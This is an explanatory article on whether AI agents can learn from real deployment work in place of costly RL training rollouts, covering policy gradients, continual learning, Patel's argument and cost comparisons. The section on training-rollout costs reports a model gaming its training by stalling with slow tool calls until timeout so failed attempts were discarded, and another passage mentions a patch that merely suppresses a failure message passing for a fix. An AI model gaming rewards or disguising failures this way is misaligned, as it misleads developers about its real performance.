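# Learning from deployment experience as a substitute for long training rollouts

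## Training agents on rollouts and learning after release

Learning from deployment experience is a proposed way to make AI agents better at long tasks. An agent is a language model that works through tools. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next action, for as many steps as the task needs. Developers now train agents mostly before release, through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises tasks in simulated environments and a training program adjusts it towards whatever scored well. This practice becomes more expensive as the tasks get longer. Released agents already do long tasks for real users, and the proposal is to use that work for some of the training. Whether this can work depends on whether real work provides what the model gets from simulated practice.

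### A bug fix in training

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent in what is now the usual way. A task of the kind they used starts with a GitHub issue, a written report of a fault in an open-source Python project. The task also includes a snapshot of the project's code, a sandbox (an isolated computer in which to run it) and a set of tests that fail now and should pass once the fault is fixed. The agent reads the issue, runs a command in the sandbox, reads the output and runs another command, continuing for dozens of steps until it submits a patch.

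A rollout is one complete attempt of this kind, generated to train the model. A trajectory is the record of an attempt (what the model saw, did and received back). A released agent also produces trajectories, and its deployment experience consists of these trajectories and whatever followed from them.

When the agent submits, a program runs the tests on the patched code. The attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, minus a penalty if it took too many steps. A score that a program can compute by checking the result is called a verifiable reward, and setting one up takes some work. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249 after checks that included running the tests 50 times and discarding any task whose results varied.

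The agent then attempts the same issue ten times from the same snapshot. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the ten attempts differ. Suppose three pass. The average reward is 0.3, so each passing attempt is 0.7 above the average and each failing one is 0.3 below it. The update makes the model a little more likely to do what it did in the passing attempts and a little less likely to do what it did in the failing ones. If all ten pass or all ten fail, no attempt differs from the average, so the trainer drops the group. Each round in the first stage of training used 300 issues, or 3,000 attempts, and the whole training ran for more than 100 rounds.

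The identical starting points matter because they make scores comparable. Ten attempts at one issue face the same code, request and tests, so differences in their scores come from what the model did, plus some luck. A success on an easy issue and a failure on a hard one would not justify that conclusion. Developers therefore put much effort into copying environments. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a widely used AI code editor, describes environments that each run on their own virtual machine. The training system can freeze a machine mid-attempt, including its memory, and fork it.

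### The policy gradient

The rule behind the update fits on one line:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(τ) · ∇ log p(τ | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and J(θ) is the average reward that a model with those weights earns. The sign ∇ (the gradient) gives the direction to move the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest, so the left-hand side shows how to change the weights to earn more reward. On the right, τ is one trajectory, and p(τ | θ) is the probability that the model produces its own part of it. The sandbox's replies are left out because they do not depend on the weights. The logarithm, log, turns a product of thousands of word-by-word probabilities into a sum. A(τ), the advantage, measures how much better the trajectory scored than a standard of comparison, and E[ ] is an average over trajectories that the current model generates.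 The trainer finds the nudge to the weights that would make each trajectory more likely, multiplies it by the advantage, and averages the results. A trajectory that scored worse than the standard has a negative advantage, which reverses the nudge.

The standard of comparison usually comes from the other attempts at the same task. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained an agent to run errands across simulated consumer apps, such as paying back a friend the sum named in a text message. They made K = 6 attempts per task and compared each with the mean of the other five:

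A(τₖ) = R(τₖ) − (sum of the other attempts' rewards) / (K − 1)

R(τₖ) is the reward of attempt number k, in their case the share of the task's unit tests that it passed. The subtraction leaves the gradient correct on average and makes it far less noisy. Repeated attempts can teach a model a lot from few tasks. Trained on 24 task scenarios, their 32-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by nine percentage points on the benchmark. Golubev and colleagues also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards within the group, while Chen and colleagues got better results without the division. Cursor omits it too, because it magnifies trivial differences when all the attempts in a group are equally correct.

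The average in the formula is taken over on-policy data, which are trajectories produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. After a single update, the existing trajectories come from a slightly different model. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that each update to Cursor's autocomplete model therefore requires fresh samples from the new version. Generating new trajectories for every small step is wasteful, however, so Chen and colleagues reuse theirs for several steps. They reweight the older data by how much more likely the new version is to produce it than the old one, and ignore cases where the two versions differ too much.

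Even a small departure from *on-policy* training can hurt results. Midway through training, Golubev and colleagues upgraded some software, which turned out to restrict the words the model could choose from when it generated attempts. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten rounds, and recovered once the team removed the restriction. On-policy training still has a large advantage, which *SERA* (2026) acknowledges in explaining why a small academic team went without it: a model that learns from its own attempts isn't limited by a teacher's ability. However, it requires machinery for generating attempts during training.

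### What length does to the cost

The horizon of a task is its length, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need. Each extra step requires another run of the model over a longer history and more waiting while commands execute, yet the attempt still ends in a single score. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a set-up in which other models imitate the sandbox and the tests, and even there an attempt can take up to 150 turns, 108,000 tokens (word fragments) of context and 5,400 seconds. At that limit, the four attempts per problem take six hours of running time in total and produce four scores. If each attempt took a working day, six hours would not be enough to finish one. Cursor saves the state of unfinished attempts because rerunning long ones after a fault is expensive. The single score also has to cover more decisions, which makes it harder to work out which actions in a trajectory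 caused its outcome, a problem called credit assignment. If the agent finds the faulty function early on but ruins the patch with a late edit, a score for the whole attempt penalizes both actions equally, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that early choices may show their effects only many turns later, though it cautions that no universal rule relates the noise in the update to the length of the attempt.

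### The same bug after release

After release, the model may encounter a similar fault in a company's private code. A developer pastes an error message into the editor and asks for a fix, and the agent makes one attempt. The developer may interrupt it, redirect it, or keep half the patch and rewrite the rest. A snapshot could restore the code afterwards, but the developer would still know what the fault was.

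A live request may also have no score. The training issue came with tests because somebody had already fixed the fault, but a live request arrives before the fix exists. The model's developer may instead get an outcome signal, meaning any observation that indicates how well an attempt went, such as a passed test, a kept edit or a complaint. Some attempts produce no signal at all.

Live requests also tend to be vaguer than practice tasks and to require larger code changes. Cursor compared tasks from its own engineers' sessions with public coding benchmarks. The median request was 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the benchmarks, and the median solution changed 181 lines, against 7 to 10. Engineers at an AI company are not typical users, but the gap is wide. In one of these tasks, a program reported failure after three tries even though the second and third had succeeded. The cause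 was a bug in the build tool, and the logs contained misleading warnings about unrelated problems. A patch that only suppressed the failure message might well have passed for a fix, at least for a while.

A single attempt also gives the update formula nothing to compare against. K − 1 is zero, so there are no other attempts to average. If the trainer instead compares the attempt with the average of its whole group, the advantage is exactly zero because the group contains only that attempt, and a trainer like that of Golubev and colleagues would discard the attempt. Updating weights from live work therefore requires a different standard of comparison.

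Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) train Cursor's coding agent on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, they argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and that training on real sessions removes the error introduced by simulating users. They expect users to respond less often as agents work unattended for longer, but they also expect each response to be more useful because users will be judging finished work.

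### Three levels of continual learning

Updating a model's weights, its numerical parameters, is only one way for a system to learn from such a session. Continual learning covers any lasting change in a system's behaviour that results from its experience after release, whatever the mechanism. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies the mechanisms by where the change is stored. The paper treats a system's response to an input x as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state. In a frozen system, z never changes, so the same input always produces the same distribution of responses, regardless of the day or user. When a system learns, inputs, outputs and feedback change z, which in turn changes its responses.

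Suppose the agent discovers, while fixing the bug, that the project's tests run only with a certain setting switched on. There are three places where that lesson could go:

- **In-context learning (CL1).** The lesson stays in the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. It affects the rest of the session and disappears when the session ends.
- **Storage-based learning (CL2).** The agent writes the lesson to an external store and retrieves it in later sessions. The weights do not change.
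- **Parameter-based learning (CL3).** The system's parameters themselves change in response to the experience, so that later sessions start from altered behaviour with nothing to look up.

CL1 is a borderline case of lasting change. It is included because context windows are now large enough that early events in a session can shape much of the later work.

A chatbot's memory feature, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, is at CL2. Pacchiardi and colleagues also put "agent skills" there. These are files of instructions for a kind of job, which the agent loads when such a job comes up. A skill file that a programmer wrote before release records the programmer's experience rather than the agent's, but it becomes a means of continual learning when the agent adds to it or corrects it based on its own work. Cursor's live-trained coding agent, whose weights change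 in response to users' reactions, is at CL3. A system can combine levels, and learning at CL2 or CL3 can serve one user or go into a single model that everyone shares.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude from the scheme fine-tuning that a customer orders, in which a person picks the examples, pays for a round of further training and uses the result unchanged. They also exclude the new versions that providers release from time to time, because these do not adapt continuously and autonomously to experience. That would exclude a new model that a provider trains on a few months of collected logs.

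This last exclusion is harder to defend because the difference is one of degree. According to Jain, most providers release a new model every few months, whereas Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of its autocomplete model and collect the data for the next step. For the coding agent, Jackson and colleagues report that the cycle takes about five hours, including a round of tests before each release. Strictly speaking, those checkpoints are also new versions from a provider. At any speed, the developer records use, scores it, updates the weights and releases the result, and no particular interval separates retraining from learning on the job.

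The interval determines how old the data are. With a cycle of a few hours, the trajectories come from the model in training or a very similar version of it. Logs gathered over months may come from a model several versions back, and the policy gradient does not apply to them without correction. They can still be used for imitation, which does not require data from the current model. Golubev and colleagues began with imitation, mainly to fix badly formatted commands. They had the original model attempt the training tasks, kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed, and trained the model to reproduce them. This raised its success rate on a batch of issues held out of training from 14.5% to 22.5%, and the subsequent rounds of fresh attempts raised it to 35%.

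## The case for learning on the job

The proposal's best-known advocate is Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He came to it out of frustration with language models, which he described in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, find clips worth posting and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would improve with practice. The models picked up his taste within a session, once he had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but they lost it when the session ended. Written instructions didn't help much. Patel compared them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then giving the next student notes on what went wrong.

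Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* applied the complaint to the AI companies' training methods. The companies were paying suppliers to build environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close. He described a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (an immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because it isn't worth building a training pipeline for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

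His third essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, offers deployment as the remedy. It carries no date, but it mentions a post about how little information RL extracts as a few months old. Patel's index of essays dates that post to 17 November 2025, so the essay almost certainly belongs to 2026. Its argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

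1. Some valuable skills cannot be practised in a simulator that a trainer can reset and repeat.
2. Practising other skills in simulators will not carry over to them well enough.
3. Real work after release reveals the missing information.
4. Models can absorb that information, and keep it, from the amount that real work supplies.
5. Skill at long tasks will therefore come mainly from deployment.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, similarly predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning predominantly from experience, as imitation of human data approaches its limits. But they count more than deployment as experience. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, they date the new era from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the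 International Mathematical Olympiad by interacting with a formal proving system. A proving system gives the same verdict on the same proof every time, so AlphaProof practised in the kind of environment that Patel thinks will run out. Silver and Sutton favour trial and error over imitation, but leave open whether the trials have to happen after release.

### Skills that nobody can rehearse

Patel distinguishes tasks that a program can check from those that are also "grindable", meaning a trainer can run many attempts at once against a simulator that starts the same way each time. A bug fix with tests is both. Ordering something from an online shop is just as easy to check, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents repeating the same checkout. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason computer use has improved more slowly than coding, alongside a shortage of image data and the space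 that video takes up in the context window. Building a business or winning an election is even harder to rehearse, because the attempt changes the world, the result may take years, and nobody can rerun a campaign with one speech changed to find out why it won.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, give this difficulty a formal statement. The usual mathematics of RL describes a set of states and assumes that an agent can reset or return to them. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a different description:

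e(h, a) = a probability distribution over the next observation

Here e is the environment, a is the agent's action, and h is the entire history of actions and observations so far. The history only grows, so the same h never occurs twice. A training program can return to an earlier h by restoring a snapshot, but it cannot return a customer's office to an earlier state.

Sutton takes a stronger position in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. An agent therefore cannot behave optimally everywhere, and has to keep adjusting rough approximations to the part of the world it is in. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective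 on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which no increase in an agent's capacity removes this constraint, because the agent is part of its environment. Sutton and Javed argue that hand-written simulators do not solve the problem either. Javed gives the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does. Somebody would have to work out how to do that before they could write useful practice data for it.

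Their interviewer objected that the newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers must have found each mismatch with the road and fixed the simulator by hand, and asked why the agent shouldn't do this itself. That is a fair question, but it doesn't answer the objection, because simulators can teach driving if somebody is willing to pay engineers to fix them. Patel similarly concedes that agents that code well enough could build their own copies of Slack and Gmail to practise computer use. Long tasks also break up into short ones, such as the steps in a tax return, many of which a program can check.

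The premise is most likely to hold for skills that depend on how particular people will react. Sutton said he cared what the investors interviewing him were thinking, and that he could not learn this from any synthetic data.

### Whether simulated practice carries over

According to Patel, the AI laboratories' main bet is that training a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general problem-solver that picks up whatever else it needs on the job. If so, a company would not have to simulate an election to build a model that can work out how to win one. Patel says whether this will work is an open empirical question.

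Patel's evidence against the bet is suggestive at best. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model trained at a short context length and then used at a long one may get worse. Patel infers that skill at short tasks doesn't fully transfer to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, since handling more text than usual is a narrower problem than planning over weeks. He also points to the money that laboratories spend on environments for particular software. Reed (2026) adds in *The Goodhart Singularity* that at Mechanize, one of the suppliers, an engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single failure seen in a leading model. But a laboratory might buy such environments even if its models could learn on the job, because teaching a common tool once costs less than teaching it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for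 browsers and terminals, but replies that most jobs depend on company-specific skills. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from what laboratories buy.

Better evidence comes from people with less stake in the argument. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Forethought, a research organisation, disagrees with Patel about where this leads, but its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) says that generalisation from RL still seems fairly limited. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, which quotes him, gives no experiment that would settle the matter.

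Optimists also reply that a model could learn a skill on the job instead of arriving with it. If an employee needs six months to become useful, a model whose context window could hold six months of work could learn the job there, without any change to its weights. Models already learn quickly from their context. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and a handful of examples in it can teach a new notation or a project's coding conventions.

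Memory is one obstacle. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. Its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold what it learned from 15 trillion training tokens, or about 0.075 bits per token. The context therefore uses roughly 35 million times as much memory per token as the weights do. A million tokens of context, which Patel equates with an hour of video, would take up 320 gigabytes. Newer designs compress the stored context, however, and Patel doesn't regard architecture as the main bottleneck.

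Having the material in the context window may also not be enough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a Google experiment in which a model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from its context. After the second language was added, the model lost much of its ability in the first. Adding components that updated their own weights as the model read restored nearly all of that ability. The model was a version of Llama 3 with about 8 billion weights, and a larger one might have done better. Still, six months of work would involve far more than two subjects. Behdin and colleagues also leave open whether a finite window allows an agent to explore and to work out which of its actions led to good results.

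### What real work reveals

Patel argues that deployment is the only place a model encounters what happens inside an organisation, what people there want from it and which mistakes it tends to make. He estimates that 30 to 50 percent of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and considers it a waste that this work does so little to improve the model.

Behdin and colleagues add that the information keeps changing, for four reasons. For a coding agent at a company, these might be that the agent's own edits alter the code it will work on next month, libraries change without its involvement, managers revise what they want, and somebody eventually brings a kind of problem that appeared nowhere in training. A model with fixed weights falls behind until its developer retrains it, then starts to fall behind again. The paper illustrates this with a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts.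 The fixed controller fails as friction builds up, while one that continues to learn keeps working.

The paper limits its claim to "measurable deployment", in which the agent cannot reach the best possible behaviour but still receives a reliable reward signal. A pendulum task provides this signal automatically, but office work may not, and the paper acknowledges that without any reward there is nothing to learn from. It also grants that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain.

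An AI could also learn the facts about a job by watching people do it. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months would yield 300 years of experience per occupation. This would capture much of what Patel wants without deploying any AI. But the recordings would not include the model's own mistakes, and they would contain little about what is specific to one position. Forethought says an AI would have to shadow the person doing the job to learn those details.

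Either way, the employer has to agree. Businesses currently prefer suppliers that promise not to train on their data, since the data may be what sets them apart from competitors. Forethought expects exclusive deals to solve this, where the trained model works only for the company that supplied the data. It notes that learning would then be slower than if many firms pooled their data. Patel expects diminishing returns. In his December essay, the first thousand AI consultants each learn a great deal from their assignments, and the next thousand learn less.

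### Learning from so little

A person can learn plenty from a week in one office, but that week supplies very little data for updating a model's weights. Patel notes that Cursor's autocomplete model learns only which edits people accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. He knows of no deployed model that learns different things for different users in this way. Models need so much simulated practice because they learn little from each example. For the same reason, they may learn almost nothing from a single workplace, which would weaken his argument.

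He suggests two solutions. The first is on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without the record of a session as it would make with the record. This stores the lessons in the weights and doesn't need a program to score the outcome. The second, which he considers much more speculative, is "dreaming", in which the model builds a simulation of the job and practises there. He cites EfficientZero, which can probably beat a novice human at an unfamiliar Atari game after each has played for two hours, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. Dreaming would preserve premise 4 but weaken premise 1 somewhat, because a job that a model can simulate well enough to practise is grindable, and deployment then contributes by showing the model what to simulate.

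In Patel's picture of late 2027, an agent works alongside someone for a full week, and the person then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the agent learned, through self-distillation, dreaming or some method not yet invented. The model becomes competent at work slightly outside its original training, which lets it take on work slightly further out. This repeats until most of its improvement comes from use, with lessons from all users reaching the same model. Patel gives no probability for this scenario, but the date is much earlier than his previous estimates. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does, and in December he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

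A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is also coarse. The developer uses it to decide whether to keep everything the model learned that week, but a model can pick up a bad habit during a good week, and self-distillation would preserve that habit along with the useful lessons.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the June essay, thought that Patel had made the problem sound more mysterious than it is. He suggested that people probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that RL can do the same. Current models are worse at this because they judge their own work less reliably, especially once training starts to exploit flaws in the judgement, and because they learn less from each update. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He has also argued that developers could already update weights throughout deployment,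 but that the logistics are a nuisance and the gain would be small without more research.

In 2025 he added that better learning on the job would not have helped agents much, because they had more basic limitations and could not yet match what a human software engineer does in three hours. That reason has weakened, since coding agents now handle considerably longer problems. If learning from deployment still yields little, the cause must be the self-judgement and the inefficiency.

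People at Anthropic have sounded more confident. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Outsiders had to guess what the evidence was. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data, work out what problem it was solving and add the lesson without overwriting old ones. Liu said nobody had demonstrated this. In September 2026, Forethought still listed learning from few examples among the things AI does worse than people.

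### Whether a better learner comes first

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false if something other than deployment solves the problem sooner, as Forethought expects. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research inside a data centre, progress accelerates, and one result is an algorithm that learns from no more examples than a person needs. Companies then collect data from real jobs within months. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI could learn to do most of the work within a year of that acceleration.

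The argument depends on the difference between a trained model and the method that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images and sound. Humans evolved their ability to learn as hunters, and they can use it to learn string theory. Poor generalisation by trained models is therefore weak evidence that a new learning method would fail outside the data centre.

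Patel had already mocked a version of this idea in December, in which an AI researcher without a child's ability to learn is supposed to discover how to learn like one. Patel compared it to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. Forethought accepts that the first automated researchers would be poor learners, but expects their numbers and speed to compensate. It also expects them to struggle with techniques they invent, because today's models understand existing techniques through millions of human posts and programs, and there would be none about the new ones. It expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

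Forethought concedes that even automating research may require data on many parts of a researcher's work. An AI company can collect this data from its own staff and systems. This looks much like learning on the job, with the AI company as the workplace.

If Forethought is right, deployment still matters, but briefly and near the end. Reed, who published his essay four months earlier, doubts that anyone can build the better learner without it. An algorithm that learns a thousand times faster gains nothing where the relevant data do not exist. He observes that there is a lot of advice on how to close an investment round but hardly any record of someone doing it step by step. Other information doesn't exist until customers or voters respond to something, so nobody could have collected it in advance. Forethought can reply that the later months of data collection are meant to supply what is missing.

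Reed's harder question is how the researchers would know they had found a better learner. Without real problems to try it on, they would choose whichever algorithm did best on their own tests, and it might not learn well outside them. Forethought suggests developing the method on some digital tasks and trying it on very different ones, along with a few from the real world. If an algorithm built for coding and mathematics also learns *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software and a government's antiquated IT systems, it will probably learn an office job too. That seems a reasonable test for on-screen work that produces feedback within the day. It is less convincing for a new business or an election campaign, where even an excellent learner has to wait for the result.

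## What deployment attempts cost compared with training rollouts

A developer pays for every attempt an agent makes in training, but customers pay for the attempts it makes while working for them. Those attempts leave much the same kind of record, so learning from them could save the developer the expense of running the model to produce training data. A useful attempt has other costs too, and some of them rise after release.

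### The bill for a training rollout

Each step of a rollout requires running the model, and the rollout also needs an environment that someone has to build and maintain. *Learning on the job* (Feng, 2026) describes how small faults affected training runs at Applied Compute, which trains agents for businesses. In one run, network trouble made about a tenth of tool calls fail. The model's responses grew shorter, although the reward didn't favour brevity, apparently because a shorter attempt had fewer chances to hit a failure. In another run, the team discarded attempts that exceeded a time limit. On hard problems, the model learned to make many slow tool calls until time ran out, so that the trainer discarded the attempt instead of scoring it zero.

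Hardware can also sit idle. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, explain how Cognition, a maker of coding agents, divides thousands of chips between generating rollouts and updating the model. The time that each job takes per update is roughly:

t_roll = B · L / (nᵢ · s_roll)

t_train = B · L · (1 + r) / (nₜ · s_train)

B is the number of trajectories in an update, and L is the average number of tokens the agent writes in each. For every token it writes, it also reads r new ones, which the trainer has to process too. The generating chips number nᵢ and each writes s_roll tokens a second, while the nₜ training chips each process s_train. The two jobs run at the same time, so the slower one sets the pace. If the training chips are faster, they wait for data. If the generating chips are faster, unused trajectories pile up. The best split makes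 the two times equal:

nₜ / nᵢ = (1 + r) · s_roll / s_train

Suppose the agent reads nine new tokens for each one it writes, and a training chip processes twenty tokens in the time a generating chip takes to write one. The ratio of training chips to generating chips is then 10/20, so a third of the chips train and two-thirds generate. Collecting trajectories from customers could free the generating chips, but the developer would still need the training chips.

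### A worked budget

An illustrative update that uses 256 tasks with 16 attempts at each needs 4,096 attempts. At 10 dollars an attempt, these cost 40,960 dollars, not counting the training pass.

The $10 figure is a round number between two extremes. Amplifying lists the average retail cost of a task on a set of coding benchmarks as $0.07 for Cursor's Composer 2.5 model and $0.44 for its fast version. The tasks took nine and seven minutes respectively, and 4,096 of them would cost about $290 or $1,800. At the other extreme, Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the open-source project OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents for a month at a cost of $1.3 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. A slower setting would have reduced that to $300,000. These totals come to about $430 or $100 per agent per day. If each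 attempt took a full day, an update of 4,096 attempts would cost roughly $1.8 million or $410,000.

These are retail prices, and a developer that runs its own model pays less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If the whole 10 dollars per rollout were inference at that margin, the 4,096 rollouts would cost the developer about $6,000. But Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has. When every chip is busy, a rollout displaces paid work, so its cost is closer to the retail price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, from an unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. Rollouts that run outside peak hours use chips the company is paying for anyway, so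 replacing them with customers' trajectories would save little.

In deployment, the same 4,096 attempts arrive already paid for. But they fall on 4,096 different tasks, which removes the comparison between attempts at the same task, and most come without a score. The costs compare as follows:

| Item | Training rollout | Deployment trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Developer pays | Metered customers pay; developer covers free use and some heavy subscribers |
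| Environment | Developer builds, copies and repairs it | Customer already has it |
| Grading | A program checks the result | Often missing, so the developer has to find or buy a judgement |
| Idle hardware | Chips may wait for slow attempts | Chips earn money, but capacity has to cover busy hours |
| Logging and filtering | Simple, because the developer controls the format | More work, because formats and quality vary |
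| Training pass | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Mistakes | Stay in the sandbox | Reach the customer |

Deployment attempts lack grades, and adding them could cancel the saving. Feng says his team still reads records by hand to find failures and assemble training data from them. Suppose a reviewer who costs $80 an hour spends fifteen minutes on each trajectory. Reviewing all 4,096 would cost $81,920, twice the price of the original rollouts.

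A model could do the reading for less. As a rough guide, The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models for safety adds about 20% to the inference being monitored. At that rate, checking the 4,096 attempts would cost about $8,200. However, judging whether work succeeded may be harder than spotting misconduct, and grading errors do harm beyond the cost of the grading itself.

The developer can also train only on the live attempts that leave a clear outcome signal. If just one in ten does, 40,960 sessions still provide 4,096 scored attempts. Discarding nine-tenths of training rollouts would be much harder to justify. This freedom to discard attempts is deployment's main cost advantage, provided that the attempts with clear outcomes can teach the model something about the others.

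### Who pays for exploration

Reinforcement learning requires failed attempts. If one of 16 attempts at a hard task succeeds, the developer has run 15 failed attempts to find one worth reinforcing. A customer who asks for the same task wants the attempt most likely to work. Having released agents try less certain approaches would produce more informative data, but customers would bear much of the burden of the extra failures.

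How much of the cost customers bear depends on how they pay. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, while individuals can buy fixed monthly subscriptions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Customers who pay by the token pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Under a subscription, the provider may absorb the cost of the extra inference, but the customer still loses time.

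If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independent attempts cost c/p per success on average. *Ten days of measuring agent runs*, a post on Cursor's user forum, found that one run in three produced nothing, which raised the cost of each successful run by half. That was one person's light use, and a week of it cost about a dollar. At a success rate of one in sixteen, though, a customer who only wanted a bug fixed would pay for sixteen attempts on average.

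Token prices also leave out the time people spend supervising. Baronio and colleagues found that large-scale RL made SWE-1.6 take more turns and check its own work excessively. After RL, the model also tended to use complex terminal commands instead of the search tools provided, so a user could have to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds, which nobody has to do during training.

Some users now supervise agents less closely. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the share of Cursor's users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Skipping that step saves the user effort when an attempt goes well, but if it goes badly, the mistake may spread further before anyone notices, and the developer loses a user reaction it could have learned from.

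### How much real work there is

Patel's estimate that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to inference was about right for 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between serving users and research (including training). Anthropic's share has since fallen. Paid serving made up no more than 44% of its compute costs in the first half of 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Free use could add seven percentage points to the later figure. Anthropic's spending on serving paying customers still more than doubled, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion.

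This compute brought in $16.3 billion of revenue, which helps to pay for training, so Patel is misleading in calling it wasted. Learning from customers' sessions would give the developer a second use for work it has already sold, but it would not free the chips that serve those customers.

There is plenty of that work. If all of Anthropic's revenue in those six months had come from ten-dollar attempts, customers would have bought about 9 million attempts a day, enough for more than 2,000 updates of the size above. That assumption is far too generous, since Anthropic's model, Claude, also does many shorter jobs, but even 1% would be 90,000 attempts a day. Published training runs are small by comparison. The run by Golubev and colleagues used roughly 300,000 attempts, if every round was as large as those in the first stage. At 90,000 a day, customers would supply that many in less than four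 days.

Steinberger's agents provide a smaller-scale check. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that they made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. That is about 150,000 attempts if each took 50 requests, or about 430,000 if each used 1.4 million tokens, as the benchmark tasks did with Composer 2.5. One three-person team may therefore have produced about as many attempts in a month as Golubev and colleagues did in their whole experiment.

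The volume is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an informal analysis in which demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and supply grows three- to fourfold. If that continues, rollouts will displace more paying work, and customers' trajectories will become a more attractive substitute. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agents' inference grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Getting more agent work out of each chip also makes rollouts cheaper, which makes the substitute less attractive.

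### The laboratories' own work

A laboratory can avoid some of these difficulties by learning from its own staff, who already use agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at retail prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, this spending has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code that month.

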